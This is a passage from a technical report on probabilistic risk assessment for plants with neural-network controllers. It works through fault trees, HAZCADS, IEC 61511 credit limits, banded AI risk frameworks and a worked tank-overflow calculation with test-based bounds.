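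|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional sensor gives no alarm | 0.0345 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 28 | 36 | 97% |
| Network gives no alarm | 0.0001 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 909 | 1.1 | 9% |
| Crew ignores the alarm (conventional sensor) | 0.001 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 28 | 1.03 | 3% |

The assumed failure probability of 0.0001 accounts for the entire apparent drop in the alarm's share of the risk, from 97 to 9 per cent, when the network replaces the sensor. An analyst cannot use a low Fussell–Vesely share to argue that a learned component needs no scrutiny if its failure probability is a guess. Birnbaum's measure is safer here because it doesn't depend on that guess.

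An initiating event has a frequency instead of a probability, so the analyst can't set it to one. For f₁, the analyst can assume the wrong action occurs every time its context arises, for example at every sudden rise in engine power.

### HAZCADS

HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems) adds unsafe control actions to a fault tree without assigning them probabilities. Sandia National Laboratories developed it in research sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute. Williams and Clark (2019) present it as a tool for cyber security in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each plant to have a cyber security plan, but Williams and Clark note that the rule doesn't include instructions for developing one.

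The method has six steps. First, analysts collect data on the plant, its systems and its hazards. Second, they draw an STPA control structure that combines the piping diagram with the map of the digital network. Third, they use this structure to identify hazardous control actions (HAZCADS's term for unsafe control actions). Fourth, they build an ordinary fault tree, which they can do in parallel. Fifth, they insert the hazardous control actions into the tree as "undeveloped events", whose causes still need analysis. Sixth, they find the cut sets and sort them by the kinds of event they contain. They can also add event trees to examine the consequences.

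Williams and Clark apply HAZCADS to an invented but representative feedwater control system. The system removes heat from a reactor through two steam generators, either of which is enough to protect the reactor, so the top event is the loss of both. The ordinary fault tree has 36 cut sets, and including the hazardous control actions increases the number to 256.

These numbers would result if any of six hardware failures or ten hazardous control actions could disable one steam generator. There would then be 6 × 6 = 36 cut sets with hardware failures alone, 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 mixed ones and 10 × 10 = 100 with control actions alone. In those last 100, digital faults could cause the loss of feedwater while all the hardware works. Eight of the system's 18 digital components appear in no cut set, so Williams and Clark suggest concentrating protection on the other ten. That advice holds only for the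 loss of feedwater, because one of the eight might still contribute to another hazard, such as overfilling a steam generator.

They deliberately stop short of quantifying the cut sets. The backward calculation is therefore an addition to the method as they describe it, but the structure makes it easy. Let h be the probability of each hardware failure and a that of each hazardous control action. If all the events are independent,

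P(loss of both) ≈ (6h + 10a)²

Suppose h is 10⁻³ and the plant accepts a total of 10⁻⁴. Hardware alone contributes 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. If one hazardous control action were certain and the others never occurred, the total would be 0.006, about 170 times the hardware contribution. To meet the limit, each action may have a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁴.

| Cut sets | Number | Share of cut sets | Share of probability at the limit |
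|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 | 14% | 36% |
| Hardware failures and control actions | 120 | 47% | 48% |
| Control actions only | 100 | 39% | 16% |

The last two columns differ, so counting cut sets is a poor way to judge how much a group contributes to the risk.

The requirement is also too lenient if the controllers for both steam generators use the same network. If a tenth of each controller's failures also affect the other, shared failures alone contribute 10 × 0.1 × 4 × 10⁻⁴ = 4 × 10⁻⁴, four times the limit. The allowed probability for each action then falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

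### Fixed limits and confinement

Some standards limit the reliability an analyst may claim. For an ordinary process controller not built to the standard, IEC 61511 does not allow an analyst to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the same limit as in IEC 61508. If the controller serves as a safeguard, the analyst may credit it with reducing the risk by at most a factor of ten.

These limits prevent very optimistic claims, but they aren't evidence that a particular controller performs that well. In the section on feedback loops, foam alone led the tank's network to cause about 9 × 10⁻⁶ loop failures per hour, and glare or condensation could easily take the total above 10⁻⁵. An analyst therefore needs some reason to believe the limit is cautious enough for a learned controller.

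Confinement goes further, with the aim of removing the learned component from the safety claim. Bye argues that a learned tank controller with limited inputs and outputs can be tested for its intended use, while conventional backup systems deal with the consequences if it fails. The safety claim can then rest on the conventional systems. Bye considers emergency shutdown systems unready for AI because that field traditionally relies on diversity, analogue backups and formal methods. Bye leaves open what counts as confined and whether unforeseen common-cause failures are possible.

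The first half of this argument is harder to make when the input is a camera image. The network may return only a single number, but its input may consist of millions of pixels, so testing can't cover every case. Limiting the output is more promising. For example, engineers can restrict how fast the controller may open a valve, so that the trip always has time to act.

The analyst still needs to know how often the controller places a demand on the trip. If the controller fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and the trip fails on one demand in 100, accidents occur 10⁻⁷ times per hour. If the controller instead fails once a month, the accident rate with the same trip rises to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly 140 times as high. Twelve demands a year also exceed the low-demand limit in IEC 61508, so the trip's own target becomes a failure rate per hour.

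The demand rate is much easier to measure than the accident rate. If the trip has not had to act for three years, the zero-failure bound supports a claim of at most one demand a year. If the trip fails on one demand in 1,000, the accident rate is then at most one in 1,000 years. Supporting that claim from the absence of accidents alone would take about 3,000 years. The calculation holds only if the trip's failure probability applies to the demands that the learned controller creates, and retraining the controller restarts the three-year count.

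### Intervals, distributions and the dominant assumption

An analyst who can give only a range for each input can still use the fault tree to calculate a range for the result. In a tree of AND and OR gates, raising any basic event's probability never lowers the top event's probability, so the analyst can calculate the result once with all the lower limits and once with all the upper limits.

These invented ranges apply to the scrubber with a learned alarm. The last column shows the result when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values.

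| Input | Low | Middle | High | Breaches per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubber failures per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability that the network gives no alarm | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability that the crew ignores the alarm | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

With all three inputs at their limits, the result ranges from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ breaches per hour, a factor of 550. The network's range has the largest effect, changing the result 26-fold, while the crew's changes it less than twofold. Testing the network is therefore the best way to narrow the result's range. If the network detects all of 300 independent scrubber failures, the upper limit on its miss probability falls to 0.01 and the upper limit for breaches falls to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

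This comparison covers only the numbers in the table, and the dominant assumption may be in the structure of the tree. Suppose one scrubber failure in 20 comes from a false fuel-flow reading that also silences the alarm. Breaches would then be nearly five times as frequent at the middle values, and no range in the table would show the increase. If the dependence between two failures is unknown, the probability that both occur can be anywhere from almost zero to the smaller of their individual probabilities. For two failures with a probability of 0.01 each, the upper limit is 0.01, which is 100 times the value for independent failures.

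Analysts can also give each input a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the result for the top event, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. This is more informative than an interval if data support the input distributions. If they don't, the choice of distribution can determine the result. Suppose an analyst knows only that a failure probability lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². The average is 0.005 if all values in that range are equally likely, but 0.0011 if all orders of magnitude are equally likely.

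Inputs from the same source need the same random draw. If two identical networks have the same unknown failure probability, drawing a separate value for each will sometimes pair a good network with a bad one, which is impossible because they are identical. For a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, separate draws underestimate the average probability that both fail by a factor of about seven, even if the failures are otherwise independent.

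### What regulators and standards ask for

Aviation guidance describes extremely improbable failure conditions as those with a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. Littlewood and Strigini observe that regulators accept compliance with DO-178 in place of evidence that software meets this figure. IEC 61508 includes an informative table of how many failure-free demands or hours support each safety integrity level for existing software. Littlewood and Strigini criticise the table's use of two-sided intervals, because a user only needs to know how likely it is that the failure probability is below a limit. Such a table would also rest on all the assumptions of the zero-failure bound if it were applied to a network, including the assumption that the component stays the same.

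Bye expects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's basic questions about risk to remain the same for AI, and argues that the safety requirements should not depend on the technology. This is one researcher's view, not a regulatory decision. Bye does distinguish between trained networks that analysts can in many ways treat like deterministic software and language models, which may invent answers.

None of these positions provides a way to calculate a failure probability for a learned component. European rules for general-purpose AI have a similar gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk estimation and modelling from developers without defining the phrase, and that experts have not agreed on what it means.

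### Banded estimates

Assessors who cannot justify a precise probability may still be able to choose an order of magnitude. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) builds a framework on this idea. The framework covers harm to society from general-purpose AI, such as damage to critical infrastructure, rather than control-loop failures, but failure data are lacking there too.

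Assessors describe how a property of the AI system could lead to harm and divide this path into steps. A simple path might be

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Team members then choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in 10¹². A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members first estimate separately and then discuss large differences. They need not agree, and the framework uses the highest estimate that remains after discussion. It also requires them to record their evidence, assumptions and reasoning.

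Wisakanto and colleagues prefer probability bands because exact probabilities would suggest a precision that assessors don't have. But the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the probabilities of several steps. If each of three steps has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the product lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The seven middle likelihood levels also cover 11 orders of magnitude, so some must be wider than a factor of ten. Neighbouring safety integrity levels differ by only a factor of ten, so a band that wide might not distinguish between them.

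The framework's summary reports the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. This keeps the worst scenario visible but doesn't show the combined risk. If fifty independent scenarios each have a probability of one in 1,000, the probability that at least one occurs is about 5 per cent. A second output counts the scenarios at each level, which helps readers notice such cases. Leveson's complaint that the width of a matrix's categories can change the ranking applies here too. At publication, the framework's spreadsheet tool was an alpha version in its first user tests.

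Jackson and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts to list what such risk models still lack. They focus on catastrophic misuse of AI and loss of control over it, but several of the problems also affect control loops. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Modelling the dependence takes much more work as inputs are added, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. Models also cover only selected scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound may be enough to choose between safeguards, but showing that a risk stays below a limit requires an upper bound.

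One approach is to build several models with different assumptions. If all of them rank the same safeguard first, that is useful evidence even if their totals differ. Sensitivity analysis can also show which inputs matter little, but a model can give stable results and still be wrong.

Validation is the hardest problem because the catastrophes these models describe have not happened, so nobody can compare predictions with outcomes. A process plant, however, can check a model against less serious events that it records, such as trips and high-level alarms. Suppose a model predicts one trip every ten years and the plant has three in its first year. If trips occur independently, the chance of at least three in a year under that model is about one in 6,500, so the analyst has good reason to reject the model before an accident occurs.

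## A worked calculation for a tank with a learned controller

This section calculates the yearly overflow frequency of an invented tank from its control structure, then works back from a target frequency to a requirement on the network. Here the network sets the inlet valve, rather than reading a camera image as it did in the earlier tank examples. All numbers without a named source are invented.

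### The tank and its unsafe control action

Liquid flows into the tank continuously and leaves at a rate that depends on the equipment downstream. The level should stay between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. The loss is an overflow, which happens at 4 metres. A level transmitter measures the level and sends the value to a neural network, which sets the position of the inlet valve. At 3 metres, an alarm with its own transmitter calls an operator, who stops the feed pump. At 3.5 metres, a trip with its own sensor closes a second valve in the inlet pipe. The level rises by at most 5 centimetres a minute in ordinary disturbances, so the operator then has at least 20 minutes between the alarm and an overflow.

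A disturbance is an event, such as a sudden drop in the outflow, that requires the network to partly close the inlet valve. Each disturbance counts as one demand and lasts until the level settles back into its band.

The unsafe control action is that the network holds the inlet valve open while the level is above 2.5 metres and rising. In the first loss scenario, the network may output the wrong valve position although it receives the correct level. In the second, the transmitter may stick at a low value, so that the network responds correctly to a false reading. Either scenario can start an accident sequence. The operator and the trip are the safeguards.

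*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) sets out when an analyst may count such a safeguard. The group, a UK body of industry and government specialists, wrote it after an overfilled petrol tank led to the Buncefield explosion of December 2005. A safeguard must be able to prevent the accident by itself, be independent of the initiating event and of the other safeguards, and allow regular testing. An alarm counts only in combination with someone to respond, enough time to do so, and a pump or valve that still works. The invented tank meets these conditions at first.

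### The inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | 50 a year | Measured, from the plant's log |
| Network fails on a disturbance within the tested range | At most 0.001 | Bounded, from 3,000 independent tests without a failure |
| Transmitter sticks or reads low | 0.02 a year | Assumed, from general failure data |
| Alarm and operator fail | 0.1 per demand | Assumed, by convention |
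| Trip fails | 0.01 per demand | Assumed, from its design |
| Disturbances outside the tested range | None at first, later 2% | Assumed |
| Network fails on a disturbance outside that range | 0.5 | Assumed |

Only the first two inputs come from observing this plant and this network. The second is the zero-failure bound, 3/3,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The plant would take 60 years to produce 3,000 disturbances, so engineers would have to run most of the tests in a simulator, and the bound does not cover the simulator's errors.

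The transmitter's failure rate is on the favourable side. In *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) give a sample rate for a level transmitter of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or 0.031 a year. In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) uses 0.1 a year for a complete automatic gauging system on a petrol tank, and warns readers not to reuse the figure elsewhere.

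The Process Safety Leadership Group accepts a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for the alarm and operator together, unless the whole function, including the operator, meets the process-industry standard IEC 61511. Chambers and Pearson found companies claiming 0.001 for operator errors, which human-factors specialists at the UK's safety regulator considered very low. Using 0.001 for the alarm and operator here would make every result that depends on them 100 times smaller. The trip's failure probability of 0.01 also requires a design that meets IEC 61511. Otherwise the analyst may claim no lower than 0.1, and all the overflow frequencies below would be ten times higher.

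### Everything independent

The frequency of initiating events is the sum of the two causes:

50 × 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 a year

Each initiating event then meets the two safeguards in turn.

| Outcome | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the pump | 0.07 × 0.9 | 0.063 |
| The operator does not, but the trip closes its valve | 0.07 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.0069 |
| The tank overflows | 0.07 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.00007 |

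The result is one overflow in about 14,000 years. There are two minimal cut sets:

- a network failure, a failed alarm or operator, and a failed trip (0.00005 a year)
- a transmitter fault, a failed alarm or operator, and a failed trip (0.00002 a year)

The two initiating events have different units, which matters if a tank fills only part of the time. Chambers's petrol tank takes 50 deliveries a year of 24 hours each, so it is filling for 13.7 per cent of the year. Chambers multiplies the gauge's yearly fault rate by this share, because a fault can cause an overflow only during a delivery. This reduction is valid only if a check before each delivery would reveal an existing fault. The frequency of human errors needs no such reduction, because it is an error probability multiplied by the number of deliveries, which already accounts for the idle time. The same is true of the network's failures,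 and applying the 13.7 per cent to them would underestimate their frequency by a factor of about seven. The invented tank fills continuously, so neither cause gets a reduction.

### One transmitter for the controller and the alarm

Suppose the plant saves an instrument by connecting the alarm to the network's transmitter. If the transmitter sticks at 2 metres, the network keeps the valve open and the alarm stays silent. The second cut set loses one of its three events:

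- a network failure, a failed alarm or operator, and a failed trip: 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00005 a year
- a transmitter fault and a failed trip: 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year

The total rises to 0.00025 overflows a year, or one every 4,000 years. The transmitter's contribution is ten times larger and now makes up 80 per cent of the total, although no component has become less reliable. Because the shared part is known, the analyst can enter it in the tree as a single basic event and doesn't need a beta factor.

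The Process Safety Leadership Group's guidance allows no credit for an alarm that depends on the failed gauge. Chambers therefore sets the alarm's failure probability to 1 for gauge faults and leaves it at 0.1 for human errors such as filling the wrong tank. Chambers and Pearson found that fuel companies submitted assessments to the regulator that still credited such alarms after the guidance appeared.

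### Disturbances outside the tested range

The 3,000 tests covered the disturbances that the engineers thought of. Suppose that 2 per cent of real disturbances, or one a year, are of a kind the tests did not cover, such as two downstream pumps stopping together. The analyst has no test results for these and assumes that the network fails on half of them.

| Cause | Calculation | Overflows per year |
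|---|---|---|
| Network, inside the tested range | 50 × 0.98 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Network, outside the tested range | 50 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Shared transmitter | 0.02 × 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | 0.00075 |

The estimated overflow frequency is now about once in 1,300 years, and two-thirds of it comes from the product of two assumed values. Another 3,000 successful tests of the old kind would halve the first row but reduce the total frequency by only 3 per cent.

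The calculation still assumes that the operator does as well in an unfamiliar disturbance as in a familiar one. If the level rises four times as fast, the operator has five minutes instead of 20 to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and stop the pump. If the operator then fails half the time, the second row becomes 0.0025 and the total 0.0027, almost four times as high.

An analyst can use plant records to test the 2 per cent assumption long before an overflow occurs. If every disturbance lies inside the tested range, the network raises the level to 3 metres at most once in 20 years. Under the assumptions in the table, it does so about once every 22 months, and the chance of six years without such an event is less than 4 per cent.

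### Working backwards from a target

Suppose the owner accepts 0.0001 overflows a year. With the shared transmitter, even a perfect network would still leave 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 overflows a year, twice the target. More training or testing of the network therefore can't meet the target, and the owner has to give the alarm its own transmitter again or install a better trip. The better trip would have to fail on no more than one demand in 250 to meet the target, assuming the network is at its tested bound of 0.001 and there are no disturbances outside the range.

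With separate transmitters, the largest acceptable failure probability p for the network follows from

(50p + 0.02) × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

50p = 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08

p = 0.0016

The network may therefore fail on 0.16 per cent of disturbances. The tests support 0.1 per cent inside the tested range, and the remaining 0.06 percentage points have to cover everything outside it. If u is the share of disturbances outside the range,

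0.001 × (1 − u) + 0.5 × u = 0.0016

u = 0.0006 / 0.499 ≈ 0.0012

No more than about 0.12 per cent of disturbances can fall outside the tested range, or about one every 17 years. Showing this with the zero-failure bound would take about 2,500 recorded disturbances, all inside the range, and the plant would need 50 years to record that many.

It is far quicker to test what was missing. If the 2 per cent are disturbances that the engineers can identify and simulate, the network may fail on up to 3.1 per cent of them:

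0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.031 = 0.0016

Just under 100 independent tests without a failure would support that limit. Such tests do nothing for disturbances that still haven't occurred to anyone.

Bye asks how much of a safety claim depends on the AI itself when conventional systems back it up. In this example, the alarm, the operator and the trip together stop all but one in 1,000 initiating events. If the network failed on every disturbance, the tank would still overflow once in 20 years, which is 500 times the target frequency. The claim therefore also depends on the network, which can fail on at most one in 625 disturbances, a stricter limit than the one in 100 assumed for the trip.

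The target of 0.0001 overflows a year would be too lenient for petrol. In Chambers's example, an overflow leads to an explosion if the weather is calm (probability 0.03) and ignition comes late enough for a large cloud to form (probability 0.8). That target would therefore mean 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ explosions a year, but Chambers allows only 10⁻⁷ because people outside the site could die.

### Valve and computer faults

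The example has so far left out the inlet valve and the computer on which the network runs. Chambers and Pearson give sample rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for a control valve and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the controller hardware. The operator's pump and the trip's valve still work if the inlet valve jams open, so these faults meet the same two safeguards. With separate transmitters and all disturbances inside the tested range:

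| Initiating event | Per year | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|
| Network failure | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Inlet valve jams open | 0.044 | 0.000044 |
| Transmitter fault | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Controller hardware fault | 0.013 | 0.000013 |
| All | 0.127 | 0.000127 |

Every row is below the target of 0.0001, but the total is above it. Chambers warns against passing an assessment by checking each row against the target separately. In the petrol-tank example, the worst of the five initiating events alone requires an additional safety function that fails on no more than one demand in 60. All five together require one that fails on no more than one demand in about 220, which raises the function from safety integrity level 1 to level 2.

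With the extra faults included, the network can fail on no more than 0.046 per cent of disturbances if the target is to be met, and about 6,500 tests would have to run without a failure. Replacing the valve with a more reliable one might cost less.

The first calculation gave 0.07 dangerous failures a year, which is below 0.088, the lowest rate that can be claimed for an ordinary control loop under IEC 61511. The Process Safety Leadership Group applies this limit to the whole loop, from the sensor to the valve, even if the plant's own records look better. Including the extra faults also raises the estimate to 0.127, which is high enough to be claimed.

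### Why the total is not a 95 per cent bound

The network's 0.001 is an upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. The same confidence level does not apply to the overflow frequency calculated from it, because the other inputs are not bounds. The transmitter's 0.02 a year, for example, is an estimate, and the true rate may well be higher.

For example, the calculated total for the shared-transmitter design was 0.00025 overflows a year. If the true rate of transmitter faults is 0.03 a year instead of 0.02, the transmitter alone causes 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 overflows a year. The true frequency then exceeds the calculated total even if the network never fails, so the 3,000 tests give no assurance about the total.

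Besides being too low as a bound, the published total would be too high as a best estimate. An analyst who considered every failure probability equally likely before the tests would, after 3,000 tests without a failure, expect the network to fail on about 0.033 per cent of disturbances, a third of the bound. With that figure, the first calculation gives 0.00004 overflows a year instead of 0.00007.

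To get a bound on the total, the analyst needs a bound on every uncertain input and has to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among them. Suppose that the transmitter's rate comes from two faults in 100 years of operation, and the trip's failure probability from one failure in 100 tests. With three inputs, each bound may be wrong with a probability of 1.67 per cent:

| Input | Value used so far | Upper bound at 98.3% confidence |
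|---|---|---|
| Network failures per disturbance | 0.001 | 0.00136 |
| Transmitter faults per year | 0.02 | 0.078 |
| Trip failures per demand | 0.01 | 0.059 |

With separate transmitters and the original two initiating events, the total becomes

(50 × 0.00136 + 0.078) × 0.1 × 0.059 ≈ 0.00086 overflows a year

This bound is 12 times the first result and well above the target. Most of the increase comes from the two conventional parts, the trip and the transmitter, because their estimates are based on only two faults and one failure. The bound still assumes that the values of 50 disturbances a year and 0.1 for the alarm and operator are correct, and that the failures are independent.

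Combining separate bounds is safe but can be very pessimistic. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) gives an example with two components that must both work, one with six successful tests and the other with eight. Their separate 95 per cent lower limits on reliability are 0.607 and 0.688. The product, 0.417, is a lower limit for the system at 90 per cent confidence, since either limit may be wrong. Buehler's 1957 method treats the system as a whole. It ranks the possible test results and finds the lowest system reliability at which a result as good as the observed one would still have a 10 per cent chance. For the same tests it gives 0.681, which lowers the upper limit on the system's failure probability from 58 to 32 per cent.

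A similar calculation could lower the tank's figure of 0.00086, but it needs test results for each input that it treats as uncertain. The alarm's 0.1 is a conventional value that isn't based on counted failures, and the network has never been exposed to the disturbances on which it is assumed to fail half the time.
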